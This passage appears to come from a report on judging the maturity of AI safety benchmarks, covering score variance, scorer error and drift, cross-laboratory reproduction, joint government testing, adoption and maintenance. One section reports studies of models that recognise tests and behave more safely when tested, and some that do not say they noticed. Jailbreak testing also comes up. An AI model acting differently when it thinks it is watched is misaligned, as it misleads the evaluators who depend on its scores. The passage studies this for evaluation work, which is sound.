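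$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of these averages across prompts, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the typical variance between attempts at one prompt.

Two hypothetical chatbots each fail on 3% of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts. The first always fails on the same 30 prompts and never on the others, so every run gives exactly 3%. The second has a 3% chance of failing on any prompt, so its score varies by about half a point from run to run. The standard error of a single run is 0.54 points for both. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.17 points for the second chatbot but leaves it at 0.54 for the first, because the first chatbot's error comes entirely from the limited number of prompts, which stays the same however many times they are run.

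Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs capability benchmarks independently, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, and publishes the mean score with its standard error. AILuminate uses each prompt once. This is reasonable for an overall score from 12,000 prompts, but it gives little information about any single prompt. A chatbot that gives bomb-making instructions one time in ten will usually pass when tested once, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting them.

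### Harness

A score difference between harnesses may be noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four common implementations of GPQA Diamond, which use different wording and have default temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) ranging from 0 to 1. Epoch AI ran the model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. But the benchmark has so few questions that these differences weren't statistically significant. Epoch AI also sees variation of this size when it reruns one unchanged implementation, so the six-point range is not evidence that the settings matter.

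The evidence is much stronger for agents, which work through a scaffold, the part of the harness that gives them tools and runs their actions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. AgentHarm probably has the same weakness, since it counts failed attempts as safe.

Epoch AI handled a large harness change well. According to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits (caps on how much text a model can read and write) on 12 February 2026. Scores improved significantly, so Epoch AI called the new version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. Three later changes, which it did not expect to affect existing scores, became versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3.

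These numbers refer to Epoch AI's implementation. The tasks didn't change, and the software images they run in come from version 2.1.0 of the original SWE-bench code. A score labelled "SWE-bench Verified, version 2" is therefore ambiguous unless the label also names the tester.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found that some hosts of open models returned empty replies, cut replies off early or ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. These faults lower scores on capability tests, which gives developers a reason to complain, but they improve scores on many safety tests because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. If a host returned nothing for a third of the prompts, a violation rate of 3% would fall to about 2%. A safety harness should count failed replies separately and send those prompts again.

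### How scorer errors change the result

A scorer's sensitivity is the share of real violations it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. If the true violation rate is $p$, the expected score is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose the chatbot's true violation rate was 2% in both March and September, and the scorer's sensitivity was 0.90 both times. In March the specificity was 0.99, so the expected score was $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 2.8\%$. By September the laboratory had switched to a scorer with a specificity of 0.97, which alone raised the expected score to $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.03 \approx 4.7\%$.

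Specificity matters so much here because nearly all the answers are harmless. In September, 62% of the answers the scorer flags are false alarms. By comparison, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would change the score by only 0.2 points.

A laboratory that knows both error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

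This correction needs a very precise estimate of specificity. If people have checked only 200 harmless answers, the margin around 0.97 is about 2.4 points, and an observed 4.7% is compatible with any true rate from zero to 4.6%. Reducing the margin to half a point takes roughly 4,500 checked answers. It takes much less work for people to read every answer the scorer flags, about 47 in 1,000 in September. That removes the false alarms but does not find the violations the scorer missed.

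Ghosh and colleagues consider scorer error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They expect it to affect the grades much less than the scores, since the reference system's score has the same bias. But dividing one inflated score by another doesn't cancel the bias. If a chatbot's true rate is 2% and the reference system's is 1%, the ratio is 2.0 and the grade should be "Fair". If the scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 (invented figures), the scores become 4.7% and 3.9%, so the ratio is only 1.2 and the grade is "Good". False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, so a scorer built to be strict can give chatbots that are worse than the reference a better grade than they should get.

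### How accurate model-based scorers are

The wording of a scorer's instructions can change a model's score by more than the difference between many models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to score six chatbots' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

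Much of the instability came from copyright requests, where the harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could shift the overall rate by about 10 points on its own. The safest and least safe chatbots kept their places, and the order changed mainly among those in the middle. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording of the instructions is most accurate. Because the wording affects the scores, a laboratory needs to publish the exact instructions along with the name of the scoring model.

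Other studies compare scorers with human or audited labels:

- Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a change in the style of the answers could raise a safety scorer's share of missed violations by up to 24 points. A developer who changes a chatbot's tone may therefore improve its score by accident.
- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven scorers on Chinese-language answers. None had both the fewest missed violations and the fewest false alarms. Models produced most of the reference labels, and experts audited a sample.
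- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy close to chance for four scorers on answers to jailbreaks and direct harmful requests. But people labelled only answers that another scorer had already flagged, so this is a result about difficult cases and not a general error rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that scorers sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of models cannot replace human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A steward should publish error rates for each hazard category, because a scorer with a good average could still be nearly useless for financial advice.

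### Scorer drift

A scorer can also change when its provider updates the model behind it. The best recent evidence comes from outside safety. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates of models that mark essays. Four of the updates clearly changed how well the models' marks agreed with human marks, some for the better and some for the worse. The models ran on a hosted platform where the same name can later point to different software, so a laboratory may not know that its scorer has changed.

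Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change and recommend a different response to each:

- If all scores move up or down but the order stays the same, the tester can convert old scores into new ones. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly of this kind and made the scorer more lenient.
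- If the order changes, no conversion can repair it, and the tester has to score the old answers again.
- If the scorer stops distinguishing between answers, the tester should not use it. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one.

In a test on code reviews, the same Mistral model distinguished good items from bad ones perfectly well. A check on one type of task or hazard category therefore doesn't carry over to another.

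To detect such changes, a steward can keep a fixed set of answers with human labels, often called anchors, and have the current scorer mark them at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot can't affect old answers, so if their marks change, the scorer must have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on general quality ratings and detected a real change of scoring model in all 60 runs. The choice of statistical test matters, because in the same study a conventional significance test, repeated after each new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

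Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 anchor calls before a new scorer goes into use. That is enough to catch a collapse like Mistral's, but too few for the chatbot example. On 100 harmless anchors, a scorer with a specificity of 0.99 would raise one false alarm on average and one with 0.97 would raise three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When violations are rare, the anchor set needs thousands of harmless answers.

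Human markers' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged pairs from the same months reduced that average to 0.19 points. A laboratory that uses new human markers each year should therefore also have them mark some of last year's answers.

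### Versions of the item set

New prompts can be easier or harder than the old ones even if the same people wrote them to the same instructions. The only direct way to find out is to run several systems on both sets. Suppose three chatbots fail on 2%, 3% and 5% of the old prompts and 3%, 4.5% and 7.5% of the new ones. Each failure rate is one and a half times as high on the new set, so scores can be roughly converted from one set to the other. If the new set reverses the chatbots' ranking, the steward should start a new series of results.

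Leaving out even a few tasks also creates a new set in practice. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the others don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI once used 477. Epoch AI estimates that its omissions hardly matter, with a difference of about 0.1 points for one model it checked. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every included task and none of the other 16. A safety benchmark should also keep the same number of items in each category. If a steward replaced half of HarmBench's copyright requests with harassment requests, scores would probably improve even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

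### One laboratory or several

Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory repeats a test with the same setup. Reproducibility is the agreement between results from different laboratories that each follow the published instructions. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}$$

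Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. The total standard deviation of a single run is then $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2$ points, and differences between laboratories account for 90% of the variance. If one laboratory averages 100 runs, the total falls only to about 3.0 points. Its result would look very precise but could still differ from other laboratories' results by several points.

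How much scores vary between runs and between laboratories determines how large a difference has to be before anyone should act on it. In this example, two single runs in the same laboratory will usually differ by less than 2.8 points ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1$), and two single runs in different laboratories by less than 8.8 points ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 3.16$). A buyer who compares one developer's score of 3% with a rival's 7%, each measured in the developer's own laboratory, would therefore learn very little, because the 4-point gap is well below 8.8 points.

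The gap between different testers' scores for the same model varies. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Other scores are much closer. Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the developer's reported 86.4%, and 70.7% for Qwen 3, compared with a reported 71.1%. Both differences are smaller than one standard error.

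A rater can't assume a standard value for the variation between laboratories, $\sigma_{\text{between}}$, and has to ask for results from several of them. Joint tests by government institutes are one source of such results. Results from two laboratories are enough to reveal a large problem, but they give only a very rough estimate of $\sigma_{\text{between}}$.

### When a system recognises the test

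A score can be perfectly repeatable and reproducible and still mislead, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of a certain kind of request in real use, but recognises half of the test prompts as a test and always answers those safely. It scores 2%. Its successor gives harmful answers to 8% of such requests in real use but recognises three quarters of the test prompts, so it also scores 2%. Every laboratory would report no change between the two, although the rate of harmful answers in real use has doubled.

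Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

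Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. That doesn't show whether models think about being tested unprompted or act on it. Developers mostly measure unprompted recognition by counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. These counts are a lower bound, since Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention that it has recognised a test.

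The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that telling a model it was being evaluated greatly reduced the bias, almost to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from that model's system card, which reports that cooperation with misuse rose modestly when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation, citing research in which recognizing a test and acting on that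 recognition varied independently.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was being tested.

A laboratory can run the prompts once as usual and once with a note that this is a test. If the violation rate falls sharply with the note, the model behaves better when it identifies a run as a test, and it probably didn't do so during much of the ordinary run. If the rate stays the same, identifying a test may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may have identified this one without the note. A comparison with real use, like the one needed for validation, can help separate these explanations.

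### A test for "stable"

To earn a good grade for stable scoring, a steward should keep everything that can affect the score the same within a version. This includes the items, the wording around them, the temperature, the tools, the number of attempts, the treatment of failed replies, and the scorer with its exact instructions. A hosted scorer doesn't meet this standard if its provider can update it without notice.

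The steward should also publish these settings, the number of prompts, and the number of independent groups among them. It should report the standard error, how much results vary between runs and between at least three laboratories, and the scorer's two error rates for each hazard category. If the scorer must stay secret, as AILuminate's does, the steward can still publish its version number and error rates.

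After a change, someone has to rerun part of the benchmark before comparing old and new scores:

| Change | What to rerun | When the scores remain comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Minor repair to the harness | Two or three systems | The differences are within the usual spread between runs |
| New scaffold, tools or token limits | All systems that remain in the comparison | Only among results from the new version |
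| New scoring model or new instructions | The human-labelled answers, then stored answers from all systems in the comparison | After rescoring, or after a conversion if the order hasn't changed |
| New or replaced items | Several systems of different strength, on both sets | The systems keep their order and a single conversion fits them all |
| New generation of systems under test | The check for test recognition | The note about testing makes little difference, and evidence from real use supports the score |

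The laboratory can use September's scorer to rescore the stored March answers from the chatbot that went from 2.8% to 4.7%. If those answers also score about 4.7%, the chatbot hasn't become less safe on this test.

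## Use by several organisations: what adoption shows

A single laboratory can rescore its own old answers, but only use by other organisations can show that a benchmark works outside that laboratory. Such use ranges from citing the benchmark to cancelling a product launch over its results. The table sorts it into five kinds, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Kind of use | What a rater can conclude | What remains open |
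|---|---|---|
| Citation | Researchers know the benchmark | Whether they ran it, or cited it only to criticise it |
| Score in a developer's own report | The developer ran some version and chose to publish the result | Which scores the developer left out, and what settings it used |
| Run by an outside tester | People who had no part in building the benchmark can operate it | Whether their score matches anyone else's |
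| Independent reproduction of a published score | Two teams can get the same result | Whether the result means anything |
| Use in a decision that could have gone either way | Someone relied on the score when it mattered | Whether they were right to |

The last kind depends on timing. Suppose a bank writes down in May that it will not launch its chatbot if more than one answer in 1,000 gives away account details, then runs the benchmark in June. Another bank signs the contract for its chatbot in May and runs the same benchmark in June for its files. Only the first bank relied on the benchmark, because the second had already committed before it saw the result. The first bank may still have been wrong to rely on it, so validation has its own line on the rating card.

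### What gets a benchmark cited

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every paper that introduced a language-model safety benchmark between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. The search covered jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). They found 31 papers and used 382 papers on the same subjects that don't introduce a benchmark as a control group.

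Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, separately tried to run each benchmark's code by following its instructions, spending at most four hours on each. This took more than 220 hours in total. If the two got different results, Chu and colleagues recorded the better one.

The code ran without changes for 39% of the benchmarks, and 16% had a flawless installation guide. The 39% is a share of all 31 papers, including seven with no code to run, although Chu and colleagues call it a share of repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code). Their percentages correspond to 12 benchmarks that ran as published, nine that ran after repairs and three that never ran. So half of the 24 benchmarks with code worked straight away, which is better than 39% but still poor. The usual faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's computer.

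Repairs can also change the test. Six of the repositories had trouble because an OpenAI software library had changed its commands. One of the two researchers updated the commands in the benchmarks, while the other wrote extra code to translate between the old commands and the new ones. Both methods worked, so two laboratories could report scores on the same benchmark after running different code. An outside run is much more useful as evidence if the tester lists every change.

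Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Citation density correlated at 0.71 with the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each.) Papers with runnable code also had a higher citation density than papers with no accessible code. The study found no significant difference between papers whose code ran and papers whose code didn't, but the code failed in only three cases, so it was unlikely to detect one. The advantage may come from releasing code, whether or not it runs.

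Measures of coding standards, such as the score from an automatic Python code checker, had no significant correlation with adoption. With fewer than 30 repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, and more after Chu and colleagues' correction for testing many factors. They could therefore have missed a modest link between well-written code and adoption. They also stress that they measured only correlations. Well-known researchers may build better benchmarks, attract more attention for the same work, or both.

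Citation density is a fair measure of how much attention a paper gets from researchers, adjusted for the paper's age, but it doesn't measure how many organisations ran the benchmark. A paper cited 300 times as an example of bad design counts the same as one cited by 300 users of its benchmark, and a company that runs a benchmark privately every week adds no citations. Even the rate at which people bookmark a project on the code-hosting site GitHub correlated with citation density at only 0.47. The sample ends in November 2024 and covers three subjects, so the results may not hold for newer benchmarks or for tests of AI agents.

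### What happened when government institutes ran the same tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a first attempt by the American, British and Singaporean institutes to get matching scores. In October and November 2024, they tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. They used capability benchmarks that they knew were probably saturated, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than the model.

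On the mathematics test GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. They then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

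A rater should record the 89.9% as the result of the reproduction, because a competent team got it before comparing logs with the two other institutes. A company that runs a benchmark by itself won't have other institutes' logs to check against. The 96.2% is evidence that the institutes found the cause.

The institutes deliberately took different approaches to a second test, SQuAD2.0, which checks whether a model can identify questions that a text doesn't answer. The American team spent extra time improving its prompts and scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. None of these scores was a mistake, because the benchmark fixed the questions but not how much effort a tester should put into getting a good result. Testers face the same choice with a safety benchmark, but there the effort goes into making the system misbehave.

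The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) summarises a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

For the third, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested agents in nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. They found few suitable public benchmarks, so they pooled tasks from seven and added some new tasks from Kenya. AgentHarm supplied 32 of the roughly 156 tasks. The team changed many of the borrowed tasks, for example by turning how-to questions into instructions to act, and wrote many of the simulated tools by hand. The results are therefore not scores on AgentHarm or any of the other six benchmarks.

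Nine governments and public bodies took part, but Singapore's institute ran the main tests for all of them. The others translated tasks and marked answers, and France and South Korea also ran their own variations. A rater who counted participants would therefore record nine users of these benchmarks, although only one ran the main tests.

The exercise did reveal faults. Two language models judged the agents' behavior, and human markers disagreed with one on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The models were usually more lenient than the human markers. For instance, models passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, whereas people counted that as partial compliance.

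Markers also found tasks with no agreed right answer, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. One simulated tool didn't accept the search commands that people use on the real website, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. Some of these faults came from the new tools and the translations rather than the original benchmarks.

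Another part of the exercise tested hacking ability, which informs safety decisions. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode, on two open models. They agreed on basic settings and then varied one at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing a single tool did not significantly affect success. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success but not the other's. In the 2024 pilot, by contrast, small software differences had changed a score by more than six points. Testers can't assume that a setting with little effect on one benchmark will have little effect on another.

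### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each company switched off some external safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests, and they exchanged results before publication.

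Each company used its own internal tests rather than a common set, so the exercise gave both companies' models an outside examination but didn't reproduce anyone's score. Their results also differed in places. Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 in OpenAI's tests, but in one of Anthropic's, where an AI system searched freely for ways to get harmful answers, o3 did no better than the Claude models. Both results could be right, because the attacks and scorers were different.

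Some apparent differences between models came from the scorer. OpenAI ran its own version of StrongREJECT, with 60 selected questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and the automatic scorer rated the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to scoring errors. In one example, a landlord asks how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 advised judging applicants by lawful criteria such as rental history, and the scorer marked this as a failure.

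The harness also caused problems. Anthropic's was built for Claude and passed tool instructions as plain text, a format OpenAI's models aren't used to. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Each company's software probably favoured its own models. However, some of each company's test cases were probably harder on its own models, because people had written some of OpenAI's test conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems.

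Both companies warned against precise comparisons. Bowman and colleagues expect coordinated exercises to remain a small part of their testing, because such exercises take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They think releasing test materials openly is easier to scale. Open release would also be more useful for a maturity rating, because several organisations could then run the same test and compare their scores.

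### Scores in developers' own reports

OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT also shows why benchmarks shared by developers are hard to count. OpenAI chose its 60 questions to cover areas that its own policies prohibit, so another developer's "StrongREJECT" score may come from different questions.

Chu and colleagues point out that no central record tracks which benchmarks people use. Anyone who wants to know which safety benchmarks the leading developers had in common in 2026 would have to check each developer's release documents. They should count a match only if the version, item selection and scorer all agree, because a count based on names alone will almost certainly be too high.

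Developers also decide which scores to publish. Suppose a new model is as safe as its rival, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of eight benchmarks. If the results are independent, the new model has a $1 - 0.5^8 \approx 99.6\%$ chance of leading on at least one benchmark, and will lead on four on average. A developer who published only the scores where its model led would be reporting true scores, but would give readers the false impression that the model is safer. Those benchmarks would also gain a prominent user for reasons unrelated to their quality.

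A score in a developer's report is better evidence of use if the developer committed to the benchmark before seeing the result, or kept publishing the score after it got worse.

### Why practitioners use public benchmarks or ignore them

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who choose between models at work about what they do with published scores. The interviews took place in September 2024. All 19 people were in the United States, and most were men. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

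All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another interviewee described working late when scores dropped shortly before a release and the team had to try a different version of the model. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

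For researchers, beating the previous best score was often enough, and one said a paper that failed to do so wouldn't get published. People in product and policy jobs needed to know how a model would behave with their own users, and many built their own tests. One interviewee, who developed safety benchmarks for a company, said public benchmarks didn't fit because his employer defined safety by its own policy. Another, who worked on medical AI, had found that results on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to the clinic.

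Hardy and colleagues compared the answers with a standard theory of why people adopt new technology. According to this theory, people adopt a tool if they expect it to help them, find it easy to use, see that others want them to use it, and have the necessary infrastructure. Public benchmarks generally met the last three conditions but fell short on the first, because people in product and policy jobs didn't find the scores informative enough. A benchmark can therefore become popular because it is convenient and others use it, even among people who doubt that it is informative.

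The finding that benchmarks are easy to use seems to conflict with the broken code that Chu and colleagues found. The interviewees were probably thinking of famous capability benchmarks such as MMLU, which have far more support than a typical safety benchmark from a university group. The study used 19 interviews from 2024, so it is better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common each reason is.

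A rater can look for companies that rejected a benchmark as well as those that use it, because a company that tried it and dropped it for a stated reason has given useful evidence. A record of real decisions will probably consist mostly of cases where a company stopped something because of a bad score, so it is weak support for using the benchmark to approve a release.

### How much adoption should count

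The case for counting adoption is that users find faults and produce results that others can compare. The joint tests support the first claim, since outside users found a faulty way of extracting answers, judges that were too lenient and a scorer that penalised polite refusals. But they found these faults by reading the transcripts. Testers who only recorded the final score would probably have missed all three, however many of them there were.

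Comparable results are also valuable. The checks described earlier, on AgentHarm and on refusal tests, required scores from many models on the same items.

The argument against treating adoption as evidence of quality is that organisations often adopt a benchmark out of habit, because its authors are well known, or because it makes their product look good. Habit can start with the software, since Inspect and a similar tool, Moonshot, come with many public benchmarks already installed, as noted by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the current name of the network of institutes). If ten testers run the same benchmark because it came with the software, they haven't made ten separate judgements that it is good.

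Popularity doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes obvious problems, either. Chu and colleagues examined JailbreakBench, a widely cited safety benchmark whose main GitHub repository had about 366 stars. An accompanying repository held 940 successful jailbreak answers in plain text, including phishing instructions, and neither repository carried a warning about responsible use.

On balance, adoption deserves a place in a maturity rating, but a rater should give credit for what users did and not for how many there are. A possible scale is:

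| Grade for shared use | What the rater needs to see |
|---|---|
| None | Only citations, bookmarks, downloads or scores from the benchmark's own developers |
| Limited | At least one organisation that had no part in building the benchmark ran this version, and published its settings and any changes |
| Good | At least three such organisations tested the same system and got scores within a margin that they had set in advance, working from the published instructions before they compared notes |
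| Strong | The requirements for "Good", and at least one organisation wrote down beforehand what score would change its decision, and then acted on the result |

A developer that tests its own product can count as an outside user if it had no part in building the benchmark, but the rater should note that it has a stake in the result. Several teams that rely on one institute's run count as one user. The rater should separately list organisations that borrowed only some of the benchmark's items and those that rejected the benchmark, with their reasons for rejecting it.

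In the 2024 pilot, Singapore's first GSM8K score was more than six points below the American one. GSM8K would therefore have missed the "Good" grade with a margin of three points but reached it with a margin of seven, so testers need to choose a margin that suits the decision. A saturated benchmark could still get the top grade for shared use.

AgentHarm would probably get "Limited". Wang and colleagues, who did not build it, ran it on 18 models. That is enough for this rating if they also published their settings and changes. Singapore's run goes on the list of borrowed items. For a run to count towards "Good", the institute would have to use AgentHarm's original tasks and scorer on a system that at least two other outside organisations had also tested.

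## Maintenance: what a steward has to do

For as long as anybody relies on a benchmark, its steward has to confirm faults, repair them and notify everyone who has published a score. For example, an institute that runs AgentHarm's original tasks next year may find that one of the simulated tools no longer works.

### Seven duties and their visible signs

A buyer can't watch a steward at work, so a rater has to look for the traces that the work leaves behind.

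| Duty | Visible sign | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | A public list of reported faults, with the date and outcome of each | An empty list, which may only mean that nobody looks |
| Publish versions and change logs | Numbered releases that state what changed and which older scores remain comparable | A refreshed web page with no record of earlier versions |
| Guard hidden items | A record of who has had access; results on fresh items beside results on old ones | A promise of secrecy |
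| Recheck validity | A dated study of recent systems | The study in the original paper |
| Answer users | A named contact, and replies to past questions | A contact form |
| Declare funding and conflicts | A list of funders that marks those whose systems the benchmark grades | A row of sponsors' logos |
| Arrange a successor | A named person or body that has agreed to take over and has copies of the items, the scorer and the stored answers | The name of the host institution |

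After correcting a benchmark, the steward also has to update the scores already published. Suppose a chatbot gave 40 violating answers to 1,000 prompts, a score of 4%. The steward then withdraws 20 ambiguous prompts, which had produced 10 of the violations. The corrected score is 30 in 980, or 3.1%. If the steward kept every system's answers, it can publish all the corrected scores the same day. Otherwise it has to test every system again, and developers may have withdrawn some of them.

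One capability index is a good example of how to keep version records. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives version numbers for many of the company's tests and lists 14 former ones, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, under "Legacy Evaluations". Readers can quickly see that a GPQA score no longer counts towards the index.

A benchmark can stop being valid even if every item in it is still correct. One developer in *Between Rigor and Reality* mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of medical advice would miss. Attacks also change. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the firm PRISM Eval adjusted prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good"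 on AILuminate in ordinary use, but safety fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. A steward therefore has to keep checking whether users think the grade covers more than it does.

A steward can do some of this checking item by item. *BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 on 1 September 2026, is a method for auditing individual prompts to find out which capabilities a benchmark really measures. A steward could use a similar method to look for safety items that mostly test reading comprehension.

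A benchmark is easiest to hand to a new steward if one body owns all of it. MLCommons gets all of AILuminate's prompts and their metadata under its contracts with the companies that wrote them, so it could pass them all to a successor. In a small research group, the only copy of the hidden test items may be in a former student's account.

### Why developers stop

Most of these duties begin after the developers publish their paper, and publication is often their goal. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five safety-benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, while the other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to.

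They mainly blamed cost and weak incentives. A developer of a mental-health benchmark said an update would need new data, which is hard to get in that field. Another had meant to keep improving his benchmark, which he had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented at a conference. He never found out whether anyone used it, so he had little reason to continue.

His experience is probably common. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Letting a benchmark lapse does little harm if nobody uses it, but a developer who gets no feedback can't tell whether theirs is one of the 12.

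The developer who did update his benchmark assumed that a prompt is valid only until he shares it, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated development as a recurring cost. The other developers also knew about leaked items and saturation, so lack of awareness doesn't explain why they stopped.

The developers in industry said that their employers, by contrast, constantly update internal tests using red-teaming, user logs and complaints, because somebody needs the results to make a decision. Companies rarely share these tests, so outsiders rarely benefit from the upkeep. The interviewers suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on how people use public benchmarks and pass it back to the benchmark developers. This would be fairly cheap, and it would address the lack of feedback on use, the one obstacle that money alone doesn't remove.

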